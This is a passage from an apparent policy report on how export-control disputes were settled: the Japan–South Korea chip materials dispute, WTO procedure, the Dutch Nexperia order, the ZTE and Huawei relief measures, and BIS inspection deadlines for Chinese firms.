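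METI denied that the change was retaliation for the court rulings. *An Update of Licensing Policies and Procedures on Export Controls*, by Yoshiaki Takayama of the Japan Institute of International Affairs, also defended the change, calling it a licensing update and "not protectionism". METI complained that officials from the two countries had not held their regular talks for three years, that South Korean law did not adequately cover goods useful for conventional weapons, and that too few people enforced South Korea's export controls. But METI also said in its announcement that "relations of trust between Japan and South Korea have been significantly harmed," which the news agency BSS reported alongside the rulings on forced labour.

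### Seoul looks for leverage

South Korea responded with two threats that it could later withdraw. On 22 August 2019 it gave notice that it would end a 2016 agreement under which the two countries shared military intelligence, mainly about North Korea. On 11 September it filed a complaint (DS590) at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

The intelligence pact mattered as much to the United States as to Japan, and Washington pressed Seoul to keep it. On 22 November, hours before the pact would have expired, South Korea suspended its notice to end it and paused the WTO case. In return, Japan agreed to restart talks between export control officials. A month later, METI slightly relaxed its rules for photoresist but kept the other restrictions.

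In spring 2020 South Korea tried to meet Japan's stated conditions by amending its trade law to cover goods useful for conventional weapons and creating a larger export control office. Japan did not lift the controls. In June South Korea restarted the WTO case, as Asia Business Daily's *Japan Unlocks Three Key Semiconductor Materials* recounts. In July the WTO agreed to set up a panel.

These events are the best evidence of what Japan was waiting for. When METI relaxed the controls in 2023, it cited improvements in the organisation and operation of South Korea's export control authority, and a regulatory framework for the three materials. South Korea had made the main legal and staffing changes almost three years earlier. METI could fairly say that it needed time to see whether a new office worked. But Japan acted within ten days of a South Korean proposal on forced labour, which is hard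 to explain if only the quality of export controls mattered.

### Ten days in March 2023

Yoon Suk Yeol, who became South Korea's president in May 2022, wanted better relations with Japan. On 6 March 2023 his government announced that a South Korean foundation would compensate the forced labourers with donations from South Korean companies. The plan left the Supreme Court's rulings in place, but Japanese companies would not have to pay.

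On the same day, the two trade ministries announced talks on restoring the export rules in place before July 2019, and Seoul paused the WTO case again. *S.Korea to halt WTO dispute process while discussing Japan's export curbs* quotes Kamchan Kang, an official at South Korea's trade ministry, who called this "a pause" rather than a withdrawal and said the process could resume if talks went badly. Government sources in Tokyo told the Yomiuri newspaper that Japan would probably lift the controls if Seoul withdrew the complaint. The newspaper's report, republished by Asia News Network as *Japan weighs lifting of strict controls on exports to South Korea* (2023), added that Tokyo was considering this with the aim of settling the forced labour issue.

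Export control officials met from 14 to 16 March. METI's *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held* (2023) records that METI reviewed South Korea's system, confirmed that Seoul would announce it was withdrawing its complaint, and decided to allow bulk licences for the three materials again. Seoul announced the withdrawal on the 16th, just before Yoon met Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, in Tokyo, according to The Korea Times' *Korea withdraws WTO complaint about Japan's export curb* (2023).

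The officials left the trusted lists for later. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that the two sides would work to restore South Korea's place on Japan's list quickly. South Korea fully restored the intelligence pact within a week of the summit and put Japan back on its own list in April. Japan restored South Korea to its list in July 2023, four years after the dispute began.

The sequence partly resembles Osgood's scheme, in which one side makes a concession before the other has promised anything. Seoul made a large concession on compensation but kept the WTO complaint until Japan acted on the three materials. It then restored Japan's trusted status about three months before Japan restored South Korea's. Each step was easy to verify because the governments had to publish it.

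The plan settled the two governments' dispute over who should pay, but it met resistance in South Korea. Some of the plaintiffs who had won in court refused money that did not come from the companies that had used their labour, and the opposition called the plan a humiliation.

### How far South Korea replaced Japanese supplies

South Korean buyers and the government had spent those four years looking for other suppliers, with very different success for each material.

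South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell from about $67 million in 2018 to $36 million in 2019 and $9 million in 2020. They were about $8 million in 2022, the last full year of the controls. South Korean companies such as Soulbrain and SK Materials learned to make very pure grades, though they still bought much of the raw material from China. A slump in the memory chip market may also explain some of the 2019 drop, but imports stayed low after that market recovered.

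Japanese photoresist was much harder to replace, and Japan still supplied about three quarters of South Korea's photoresist imports in 2022. The South Korean government said that Japan's share of the most advanced kind, used with extreme ultraviolet light, had fallen below half by 2021 because buyers had turned to Belgium. But the Belgian supplier was a joint venture with a Japanese company, JSR, so South Korea had moved some of its supply outside METI's control while still relying on Japanese know-how.

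The South Korean government reported in 2021 that imports of fluorinated polyimide from Japan had fallen almost to zero. Kolon Industries, a South Korean company, could make a similar film, and phone makers had begun using very thin glass instead.

Lifting the controls therefore could not restore the market that Japanese hydrogen fluoride makers had lost. A control that a government means to trade away becomes less valuable as buyers find substitutes, and the government's own exporters lose sales. Japan's controls were mild and it still approved shipments, but customers switched to other suppliers because of the risk of delay. South Korea still depended on Japan for the products that were hardest to copy, and the most advanced AI chips are similarly hard to copy.

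### What the World Trade Organization can contribute

South Korea's WTO complaint was useful mainly because South Korea could offer to drop it in return for concessions from Japan. Under WTO procedure, a government that objects to another's measure must first request consultations. If these do not settle the dispute within 60 days, it can ask for a panel of experts to judge the case. It can pause or withdraw the complaint at any point. The consultations also gave officials from the two countries a reason to meet.

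The WTO has also ended an export restriction by ruling against it. Its rules generally forbid governments from limiting exports through quotas or restrictive licensing. China defended its export quotas on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum partly as conservation, but it lost the case in 2014 and dropped the quotas the following year.

There are two obstacles to repeating this with chip controls. One is the security exception in Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the treaty that governs trade in goods. It lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in circumstances that include trade in arms, trade in other goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment, and "war or other emergency in international relations."

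The United States argues that each government decides for itself whether the security exception applies, so a WTO panel has nothing to review. Panels have disagreed with this view. In a 2019 case about Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit, the panel held that it could check objectively whether an emergency existed. It still gave Russia wide latitude in choosing its response and ruled in Russia's favour. In December 2022, panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium because they did not consider global overproduction of metal serious enough to count as an emergency.

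The American case for chip controls would be much stronger than the case for steel tariffs. Washington could argue that advanced chips indirectly supply China's armed forces, and would then not need to prove an emergency. China could reply that the controls also cover chips for online shops and universities. A panel that accepted the link to military supply would probably have to decide how close that link must be, and no panel has settled this for goods with both civilian and military uses.

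The other obstacle is that the WTO has no working appeal body. METI's *Cabinet Approval on the participation in the MPIA* (2023) explains that WTO dispute settlement has two tiers, panels and the Appellate Body. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses before a panel can therefore block the ruling's adoption by appealing. The United States did this with the steel and aluminium rulings in January 2023.

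WTO members agreed in 2022 to hold talks aimed at a fully working dispute settlement system by 2024. According to METI, negotiators collected more than 230 separate interests that members wanted a reform to address, but 2024 ended without one. Some members use a substitute appeal procedure, which Japan's cabinet agreed to join on 10 March 2023, while relations with Seoul were improving. The procedure binds only governments that have joined, and neither South Korea nor the United States had. If South Korea had won DS590, Japan could therefore still have blocked the ruling.

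China's December 2022 WTO complaint against the American chip controls (DS615) ran into both problems. The United States replied that the WTO was not the place to settle national security questions. By 2025 China had not requested a panel, so the case remained in consultations. Winning would have given China a legal argument but probably would not have changed the controls. China may also not have wanted a strict reading of the security exception, since it would need the same exception to defend its own restrictions on gallium and germanium.

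DS615 might still be useful as a case Beijing could withdraw in a wider settlement, as South Korea did with DS590. But this would be a small concession, because the United States has already shown that it would ignore an unfavourable ruling, whereas Japan wanted to be rid of a case that could have embarrassed it.

### The Dutch order on Nexperia

Nexperia is based in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, and grew out of the electronics company Philips. Chinese investors bought it in 2017, and the Chinese company Wingtech acquired a majority stake in December 2019. The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in 2024, and its Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended the listing to subsidiaries such as Nexperia.

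Nexperia's factories in Europe and China depended on each other. European plants, mainly in Germany and Britain, made silicon wafers, the discs on which chips are formed. Plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut the wafers into chips, then packaged and tested them. The company's Chinese arm told Yicai Global that about 70% of shipments came from the plant at Dongguan in southern China (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*).

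The Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, sent parliament a timeline of what followed. According to Karremans (2025), in *Bedrijfslevenbeleid*, his ministry received reports from 18 September that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving money, technology and know-how to a foreign company he controlled. Managers also had advanced plans to close or sharply reduce the European sites. On 30 September the minister issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before.

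The order let the minister block or reverse company decisions that endangered Nexperia's future as a European business, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). It also barred changes to assets, intellectual property, business activities and staff for a year, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains. Ordinary production could continue, and the state did not take ownership of the company.

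The day after the order, several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for company disputes, to investigate the firm. The court suspended Zhang and later placed all but one of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under a manager it appointed. These measures were legally separate from the minister's order, although the Dutch state joined the case to explain the order.

The role of American pressure in the Dutch action is disputed. The minister says he acted to protect European supplies, and he decided in principle on 25 September, before the United States published its rule. But American officials had told the Dutch government that Zhang should be replaced, according to an Associated Press report in The Washington Times (2025). The Dutch government says it was trying to secure Nexperia's exemption from the American rule. The two motives are compatible, because American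 restrictions would also have made Nexperia an unreliable supplier.

### Seven weeks to a suspension

On 4 October China told the Dutch that an export control on Nexperia's Chinese sites would take effect the same day. Customers could receive chips from those sites only if the Chinese authorities granted a licence. Uncertainty and slow licensing soon led to shortages. Honda had to halt production of some cars and Mercedes-Benz looked for other suppliers, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*.

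The first relief came from talks that did not include the Dutch. After the American and Chinese presidents met in Busan at the end of October, the White House announced that China would let Nexperia's Chinese plants resume exports. Companies could apply for exemptions from the Chinese control. A Dutch delegation held talks in Beijing on 18 and 19 November, and Karremans suspended his order on the 19th.

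In a letter the same day, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Bedrijfslevenbeleid* (2025), he gave parliament his reasons for the suspension. He trusted that China would keep granting licences to companies from all countries, and that chips would actually arrive. He saw no sign that Nexperia's managers were continuing the conduct that had worried him, and the court's measures also gave him confidence. Nexperia still had to inform him whenever it moved production equipment or know-how between its sites.

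This is fairly close to a conditional pause, since the minister named the Chinese conduct he was relying on and customers could report whether chips were arriving. But he set no review date and did not say he would reinstate the order if exports stopped. China similarly kept its control in place and granted exemptions from it. Each government could therefore resume pressure without writing a new measure.

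In the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), Karremans called the suspension "a constructive step" and described China's measures as a show of goodwill. But in December China's trade minister told his German visitor that the Dutch should end their "inappropriate administrative interventions," according to a report republished by Design & Reuse.

The order could last at most a year anyway, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention*, so it expired at the end of September 2026 unless the suspension paused that period. By then the dispute over the company had moved to the courts.

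### A company in two halves

Nexperia's headquarters in Nijmegen had stopped sending wafers to its plant in Dongguan in October 2025, saying that the Chinese arm refused to pay for them and had opened unauthorised bank accounts. The Chinese arm stopped taking instructions from headquarters. Neither government's relief addressed this dispute within the company.

In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended. It found signs that he had changed the company's strategy without internal consultation "under the threat of upcoming sanctions," and said Nexperia needed calm. In May Wingtech sued Nexperia in China for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion). A Dongguan court then froze Nexperia's shares in its Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026) notes that no settlement dividing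 those subsidiaries can close before then unless the court lifts the freeze.

In July 2026 the governments agreed to make it easier to settle the business dispute through consultation, according to *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp* (任, 2026), an article on a Chinese state-run website. But the litigation grew, and on 3 November Nexperia announced a suit in the Netherlands against Wingtech and Zhang. Wingtech put the claim at $2 billion and rejected all the allegations, according to The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*.

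On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business or its court-appointed managers' search for investors. It also told Wingtech to withdraw two claims from a lawsuit in Dongguan, one of which demanded all of Nexperia's shares free of charge if the Dutch investigation went ahead. Fines could reach €300 million. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) bases most of these details on a machine translation of Wingtech's own stock exchange filings. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

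One possible settlement is to divide Nexperia. Wingtech says the court-appointed managers proposed a "Two Circles" structure, in which Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and a minority stake in the rest, which outside investors would control. Wingtech called this expropriation but said it remained willing to talk. The managers accuse Wingtech of misrepresenting confidential discussions and say they are not currently trying to split the company.

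Both halves of Nexperia have been adapting to operate without each other. According to IO+'s *Nexperia expects an end to chip shortages* (2026), Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines, and its interim chief executive expected the worst shortages to end by the close of 2026. Nieuws.nl's *Nexperia ziet omzet verder groeien na breuk met Chinese tak* (2026) reported that its revenue grew again in the third quarter. The Chinese arm says it now gets nearly all its wafers from Chinese suppliers and shipped more than 40 billion chips in eleven months. These are its own claims, though Yicai's reporting also describes a rebuilt supply chain.

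As the shortages ease, carmakers have less reason to press the governments for a settlement. Wingtech has more to lose from delay, because its sales fell by more than 90% in the first half of 2026 and its shares carry a warning that the Shanghai exchange may delist them.

### Why only one dispute closed

| | Japan and South Korea | The Netherlands and China |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions | Individual licences for three materials; removal from both trusted lists | Dutch power to block Nexperia's decisions; Chinese licensing of its exports |
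| Time from first measure to main relief | 44 months | About 7 weeks |
| What came just before relief | South Korea's compensation plan | The US–China deal and Chinese export permits |
| Form of relief | Bulk licences and trusted status restored | Order suspended; exemptions from the Chinese control |
| What remained open | Some plaintiffs' objections to the compensation | Who owns and controls Nexperia |

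The Nexperia measures caused immediate damage, so both governments had reason to hurry. In the dispute between Japan and South Korea, Japan kept approving shipments and South Korean chipmakers kept working, so the two governments could wait for a change of president in Seoul. The urgency in the Nexperia dispute brought faster relief but left little time to deal with the cause.

Japan's and South Korea's alliances with the United States do not alone explain the full reversal. Washington wanted its allies to cooperate against North Korea and China, but it had wanted the same in 2019, and the controls lasted until Seoul offered a way round the court rulings. The alliances gave both governments more to gain from a settlement, but reaching one still required a concession.

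Both disputes centred on courts that neither the South Korean nor the Dutch government could simply overrule. The South Korean government could leave its Supreme Court's judgment standing because it concerned money, which others could pay. The Nexperia case is about who runs a company, which a foundation cannot settle on Wingtech's behalf. A buyer could pay Wingtech for its shares only if Wingtech agreed to sell or a court forced it to.

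The Nexperia dispute also has causes outside the Netherlands and China. The court-appointed managers argue that returning control to Wingtech would endanger the business because of export controls in several major countries. The Dutch government can suspend its own order, but it cannot promise that the United States will treat a Chinese-controlled Nexperia like any other chipmaker.

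## Relief for single companies: ZTE and Huawei

ZTE and Huawei, both from Shenzhen, make equipment for mobile phone networks. Both relied on American parts and got into legal trouble in the United States over business with Iran. In April 2018 the Commerce Department cut ZTE off from American parts. It restored access three months later in return for a fine, new management and ten years of outside supervision. The department has restricted sales to Huawei since May 2019. It has granted suppliers many exceptions but has never told Huawei what would end the restriction.

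### How ZTE lost its suppliers

Between 2010 and 2016, ZTE shipped $32 million of American network equipment to Iran and made 283 shipments of phones to North Korea, according to TRT World's *US fines China's ZTE $1.2B for violating Iran, DPRK sanctions*. In March 2017 it agreed to plead guilty and accept penalties of $1.19 billion. It paid $892 million, and BIS suspended the other $300 million for seven years, along with a denial order that would bar ZTE from receiving anything subject to US export rules. A denial order is harsher than an Entity List entry because nobody can use the ordinary licensing process to get an exception.

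The settlement also required ZTE to tell investigators the truth. ZTE told the US government in letters in 2016 and 2017 that it had disciplined or would soon discipline 39 employees involved in the violations. When BIS asked for details in February 2018, ZTE admitted it had not sent the promised letters of reprimand. It had also paid nearly all the employees their 2016 bonuses.

ZTE argued that no rational company would risk a ban that would "effectively destroy the Company" just to avoid cutting some bonuses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied in its *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* that ZTE had taken irrational risks throughout the investigation. BIS reasoned that if $892 million had not made ZTE honest, another $300 million probably would not either. On 15 April it activated the full seven-year ban.

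By early May ZTE had stopped its main operations. The law firm alert *Commerce Lifts Ban on ZTE* explains that the ban also hurt ZTE's customers, because it stopped American companies from supplying updates and patches for ZTE networks and phones already in use.

### A favour to Xi

ZTE asked BIS to lift the ban, and Beijing made the same request in trade talks, according to IR Global's *Export Ban on Chinese Company to be Lifted in Light of Fine*. On 13 May President Trump announced that he and President Xi were working to get ZTE back into business, adding, "Too many jobs in China lost." He did so against the advice of law enforcement and intelligence officials, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018). Trump later said Xi had asked him to look into the case, and his trade adviser Peter Navarro called the decision a personal favour to Xi.

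China appears to have given little or nothing in return. Press reports had linked ZTE's fate to Qualcomm's planned purchase of the Dutch chipmaker NXP, which needed Chinese approval. Chinese regulators did not approve it in time, and Qualcomm abandoned the deal in July. Lifting the ZTE ban removed one grievance but did not stop the trade war. The United States began collecting its first large round of tariffs on Chinese goods on 6 July, a week before the ban ended, and China retaliated the same day.

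Many members of Congress thought Trump had traded away a law enforcement matter. In June the Senate passed a defence bill with a clause that would have restored the ban. The House version would not have restored it, and House and Senate negotiators dropped the clause in July. The final law barred federal agencies from buying ZTE and Huawei equipment but left the settlement in place.

### The terms of ZTE's return

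ZTE signed the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Superseding Settlement Agreement* on 7 June 2018. It set a civil penalty of $1.761 billion, of which ZTE had already paid $361 million in 2017. ZTE had 60 days to pay another $1 billion and 90 days to put the remaining $400 million in escrow, a locked account at an American bank. It gets the $400 million back if it complies for ten years. The main other terms were:

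- Within 30 days, ZTE had to replace its entire board and that of a subsidiary. It also had to dismiss all executives at or above the rank of senior vice president, and any other officer responsible for the misconduct.
- BIS would choose a compliance coordinator to serve for ten years at ZTE's expense, with an expected staff of at least six. The coordinator would have access to all staff, records and sites relevant to export compliance, and report to BIS as well as to ZTE's management.
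- ZTE had to submit nine audits, with its chief executive and chief legal officer certifying its compliance under penalty of perjury.
- US officials could check how ZTE used American goods, even inside China.
- BIS suspended a new ten-year denial order. If ZTE breaks any condition, BIS may activate the order and take the $400 million, and ZTE cannot appeal.

BIS ended the April ban on 13 July, once ZTE had paid the fine and arranged the escrow.

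The ZTE case is the clearest example of conditional relief in US technology controls on China. ZTE knew what it had to do and by when, inspectors worked inside the company, and both sides had agreed in advance on the penalty for a new breach. BIS can choose whether to impose that penalty, although it is often described as automatic. This means BIS can avoid ruining ZTE over a late audit, but it also leaves room for another appeal from one president to another.

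The US Commerce Department's usual understanding with China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) on inspection visits did not apply to checks inside China on ZTE's transactions after 2 March 2017. But the Chinese government kept some influence, because ZTE may withhold documents that contain Chinese state secrets if it lists them and promptly asks Beijing for permission to release them.

### Ten years of probation

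Compliance Week's *The ZTE Department of Commerce Monitor* explains that ZTE had two sets of monitors because a federal court in Texas had already appointed one after the company's 2017 guilty plea. In October 2018 the judge ruled that the false statements about discipline had also violated ZTE's court probation, and extended the probation by two years, to March 2022. Near the end of that period, prosecutors accused a former ZTE research director of conspiring to bring Chinese workers into the country on visas meant for university researchers. The judge found that ZTE had violated its probation again, but let the term end without a further penalty.

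That ruling arguably gave BIS grounds to bring back the ban, since the 2018 agreement requires ZTE to comply with its criminal sentence, but BIS did not do so. The coordinator's reports go to BIS and ZTE, so outsiders have little evidence of how well the monitoring has worked day to day.

Freifeld and Lynch (2025), in *China's ZTE may pay over $1 billion to the US*, reported that the Justice Department was investigating whether ZTE had bribed foreign officials to win contracts in South America and elsewhere. According to one of their sources, the most recent bribery dated from 2018, and the Commerce Department was reviewing whether ZTE had broken that year's agreement. ZTE confirmed it was in contact with the Justice Department and said it opposed all corruption. Without a settlement, which the sources said Beijing would also have to approve, the United States could reinstate the suspended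 ban. No outcome seems to have become public by November 2026.

The agreement bound only BIS, and other agencies have kept adding restrictions. In June 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, moved to extend its import ban to older ZTE and Huawei equipment (Deng, 2026, *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech*). Two months later it proposed fining ZTE and another Chinese company for not disclosing all their corporate identities (Dreid, 2026, *FCC Wants To Fine Covered Chinese Cos. $188K*). ZTE can therefore buy American chips, but it is losing what remains of its American market.

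### Huawei's temporary licence

On 16 May 2019 BIS put Huawei and 68 affiliates on the Entity List, on the grounds that Huawei might have broken US sanctions law. Four days later it issued a temporary general licence, which suppliers could use without applying individually. The licence covered maintaining existing networks, supporting existing phones and other devices, and disclosing security flaws, according to *Trump Administration Further Extends Huawei Temporary General License*. It did not cover parts for new Huawei products. BIS had issued similar short-term licences for ZTE's networks and phones in 2018, according to WorldECR's *US Department of Commerce terminates denial order for ZTE*.

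BIS extended the Huawei licence five times:

| Licence issued or extended | New end date | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2019 | 19 August 2019 | BIS had listed Huawei four days earlier |
| 19 August 2019 | 18 November 2019 | BIS listed 46 more Huawei affiliates the same day |
| 18 November 2019 | 16 February 2020 | The US and China were negotiating a limited trade deal |
| February 2020 | 1 April 2020 | The two countries had signed the deal in January |
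| March 2020 | 15 May 2020 | The two governments were trading blame over Covid-19 |
| 15 May 2020 | 13 August 2020 | BIS restricted foreign-made chips for Huawei the same day |

When the licence ended in August 2020, BIS kept only a narrow permission for security work on existing networks. Within days it added 38 more Huawei affiliates to the Entity List and tightened the rule on foreign-made chips.

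The licence was probably not a way to calm relations with China, since BIS was less generous with extensions when relations improved. In February 2020, a month after the trade deal, BIS extended the licence for only 45 days. The extension in May was for 90 days, and it came with the harshest measure yet against Huawei.

China may have delayed its blacklist of foreign companies while Huawei still had some relief, but US restrictions on the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat explain the timing better. China announced plans for the blacklist two weeks after the Huawei listing. It published the rules in September 2020, a month after the licence ended and one day after Washington announced the app restrictions.

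The Commerce Department itself gave domestic reasons for the November extension. Its secretary, Wilbur Ross, said it would let carriers keep serving customers in some of the most remote parts of the United States (Tzinova, 2019, *Commerce Department Extends the Temporary General License for Huawei*). Small rural carriers had bought Huawei equipment because it was cheap. The department also wanted to give companies time to find other suppliers, according to Converge Digest. Replacing the equipment took much longer than the licence lasted. In March 2020, Congress created a programme to pay for the replacement, but it did not provide the first $1.9 billion until that December.

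Huawei also used the time to stockpile. Its inventories grew by about 73% during 2019, to 167 billion yuan (roughly $24 billion), according to its accounts. It could stockpile mainly because suppliers could still ship many goods from outside the United States. Critics sometimes blame the temporary licence, but it did not allow sales of parts for new products. When BIS restricted foreign-made chips in May 2020, it gave factories 120 days to deliver orders already in production, so TSMC kept supplying Huawei until mid-September.

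### Individual licences and their revocation

The individual licences were more closely tied to diplomacy. A week after the listing, Trump called Huawei very dangerous but said he might include it in a trade deal. When he met Xi in Osaka in June 2019, the two agreed to restart trade talks, and Trump said American companies could sell to Huawei again. The Commerce Department narrowed this to sales that did not threaten national security, and issued the first licences only in November. By then the two countries had raised tariffs on each other again. The trade deal of January 2020 did not address Huawei's listing.

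From August 2020, BIS was more willing to license products for older technology than for 5G. Qualcomm could sell chips for 4G phones to Huawei, and Intel could sell it processors for laptops. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS approved 113 licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers, according to figures that a congressional committee released. Actual sales were probably much lower, because a licence's value is the most a company may ship.

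These licences let American companies keep some sales to Huawei but gave Huawei no lasting right to buy. By early 2023 the Biden administration had reportedly stopped approving most new licences. In April 2024 Huawei launched a laptop with a new Intel processor, which angered Republicans in Congress. The next month the Commerce Department revoked several licences, including some held by Intel and Qualcomm. Neither Huawei nor the Chinese government had broken a condition that would explain the decision.

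Beijing protested but announced no countermeasure. By then Huawei needed the licences less. In 2023 it had begun selling a phone with an advanced processor that it had designed and SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, had manufactured. If the licences had been preventing a wider dispute, removing them should have had more effect.

### Why Huawei has no equivalent settlement

BIS banned ZTE for particular offences, so it could ask ZTE to admit them, pay a fine and accept supervision. Huawei's listing also began with an accusation about Iran, but American officials increasingly treated the company itself as a security threat. New managers and regular audits would not remove that worry. Huawei also contested the criminal charges, while ZTE pleaded guilty.

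Huawei could also hold out longer than ZTE. It designed many of its own chips and had large stocks, whereas ZTE's main operations stopped within a month. Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021, but it survived and now makes AI chips that compete with Nvidia's in China.

One part of the Huawei dispute ended in a bargain. Canada arrested Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, in December 2018 at the request of the United States, and China detained two Canadians days later. In September 2021 Meng reached a deal with American prosecutors and flew home. China released the two men at almost the same time, but Huawei stayed on the Entity List.

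BIS still enforces its restrictions on Huawei. In 2026 it fined the German company Bosch about $36 million over two subsidiaries' sales of sensors and software to Huawei, according to Mondaq's *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy*. In October it announced a $2 million settlement with an American company that had supplied software to Huawei's Japanese subsidiary, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026).

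On 24 November 2026 a New York jury convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud, sanctions violations and conspiracy to steal trade secrets, but acquitted it of racketeering. Huawei plans to appeal, and the judge will sentence the company in September 2027, according to The Business Times' *Huawei convicted in sprawling US criminal trial over Iran business* (2026). The sentence may include a large fine, but paying it would not take Huawei off the Entity List. Removal would still require a unanimous committee vote.

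## Relief in return for inspection: the Unverified List and validated end users

ZTE let American inspectors in because it could not survive without American parts. In October 2022 BIS put similar pressure on the Chinese government, which decides whether American officials may visit a company in China. BIS set deadlines after which it would restrict companies it could not inspect, and offered to lift the restrictions after a successful visit. This won some cooperation from Beijing. An older scheme, validated end user status, let approved plants in China receive American chipmaking equipment without individual licences. It mainly eased relations with South Korea and Taiwan, whose companies own the plants, and BIS withdrew it in 2025 without accusing any of them of a breach.

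### What happens when a check fails

An end-use check is a visit to a foreign buyer or another company involved in a shipment. US officials may visit before BIS issues a licence, to see whether the buyer is genuine, or after delivery, to see whether the goods are where they should be. In China they need the help of MOFCOM, which schedules each visit and sends its own officials along. This is done under a 2004 understanding that followed the 1998 arrangement for supercomputers.

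According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022), a check can fail because officials find nobody at the address, the company cannot show them the goods, or the host government ignores the request or delays the visit. In any of these cases, BIS may put the company on the Unverified List.

The Unverified List is milder than the Entity List. A company on it can no longer receive goods under licence exceptions. To buy goods that need no licence, it must first give the seller a signed statement, and the seller must file an electronic record of each physical shipment. The company can still buy American goods, but suppliers have more paperwork and a reason to be wary.

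BIS was removing companies from the Unverified List well before 2022. In October 2020, it removed 40 parties, some of them after successful checks, and added 26 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020). But a government that blocked a check faced no deadline, and its companies could stay on the list for years without facing tighter restrictions.

### Two periods of 60 days

Matthew Axelrod, then the head of export enforcement at BIS, set out a new procedure in a memo on 7 October 2022, the day BIS released the first AI chip controls. Thompson Hine (2022) and Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* describe the steps:

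1. BIS requests a check. If the host government's inaction prevents it for 60 days, BIS starts adding the company to the Unverified List.
2. If the government still prevents the check for another 60 days, BIS asks the committee that runs the Entity List to add the company to that list.
3. If officials complete the check and are satisfied that the company is genuine, BIS takes it off the Unverified List.

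For companies already on the Unverified List, the second period began on the day of the memo and so ended on 6 December.

BIS also amended its regulations that day so that "sustained lack of cooperation" by a host government could justify adding a company to the Entity List. A company willing to receive inspectors could therefore still face the harsher restrictions because of its government's conduct. BIS reasoned that a company it cannot check might be passing goods on, regardless of who prevented the check.

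The second deadline mattered more than the first because the Entity List is much harder to leave than the Unverified List. Removal from the Entity List takes a unanimous vote, while a single BIS official can remove a company from the Unverified List once it has shown that it is genuine. The Chinese ministry therefore had a strong reason to arrange visits during the second 60 days.

Neither step was automatic. The deadlines were in a policy memo, which BIS could change without amending any regulation, and the committee still had to vote on each Entity List entry.

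### What Beijing allowed

The notices show how many companies BIS added and removed:

| Date | Added to the Unverified List | Removed from it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | 26 in all countries | 40 in all countries |
| October 2022 | 31, all in China | 9, all in China |
| December 2022 | – | About 25 in China after successful checks |
| August 2023 | – | 33, of which 27 in China |
| October 2024 | 8, of which 3 in China | – |

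The December 2022 figure is approximate because counts differ. The law firm alert *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies* gives 27 removals after successful checks, while press reports give 25 Chinese companies. The removals of December 2022 and August 2023 together imply that BIS completed at least about 50 satisfactory checks in China within about a year. The total must be higher, since officials also visit companies that are not on the list.

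BIS announced the December removals nine days after the deadline for companies already listed. The timing suggests that the threat worked, but it was not the only influence on Beijing. The nine companies that BIS removed on 7 October had passed their checks before the memo came out, so the ministry was already allowing some visits. One of the nine was a unit of WuXi Biologics, a large maker of biological drugs. Presidents Biden and Xi also met in Bali in November 2022 and agreed to improve communication, which may have made the ministry more willing to help.

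The pandemic is a weaker explanation. Travel restrictions had made visits difficult since 2020, but China kept most of them until December 2022, and many of the checks must have taken place by then.

BIS applied the same policy to Russia. The Russian government did not allow checks, and in December 2022 BIS moved nine Russian parties from the Unverified List to the Entity List. By then the United States had already cut off most technology exports to Russia over the invasion of Ukraine, so Moscow had little to gain by cooperating, whereas China still had a lot of ordinary trade to protect.

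BIS also moved Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) from the Unverified List to the Entity List that month. YMTC is China's largest maker of NAND flash, the memory that phones and data centres use to keep data when the power is off. BIS had put the company on the Unverified List in October. Export Compliance Daily (2022) reported that American lawmakers had by then been urging the agency for months to put YMTC on the Entity List. BIS justified the December move by citing the risk that YMTC would supply Huawei and the surveillance company Hikvision, which were both already on the Entity List.

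Under the new policy, a successful check should have protected YMTC from the penalty for blocked inspections, but it could not protect the company from being added to the Entity List on other grounds. A Chinese official deciding whether to allow a visit would have noticed that opening a factory to inspectors might not keep the company off the list and might give them evidence against it.

The August 2023 removals came about a week before Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, visited Beijing. The Chinese ministry welcomed the removals as good for trade between the two countries' companies. In October 2024, however, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2024) added three more parties in China.

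### An exchange with the Chinese government

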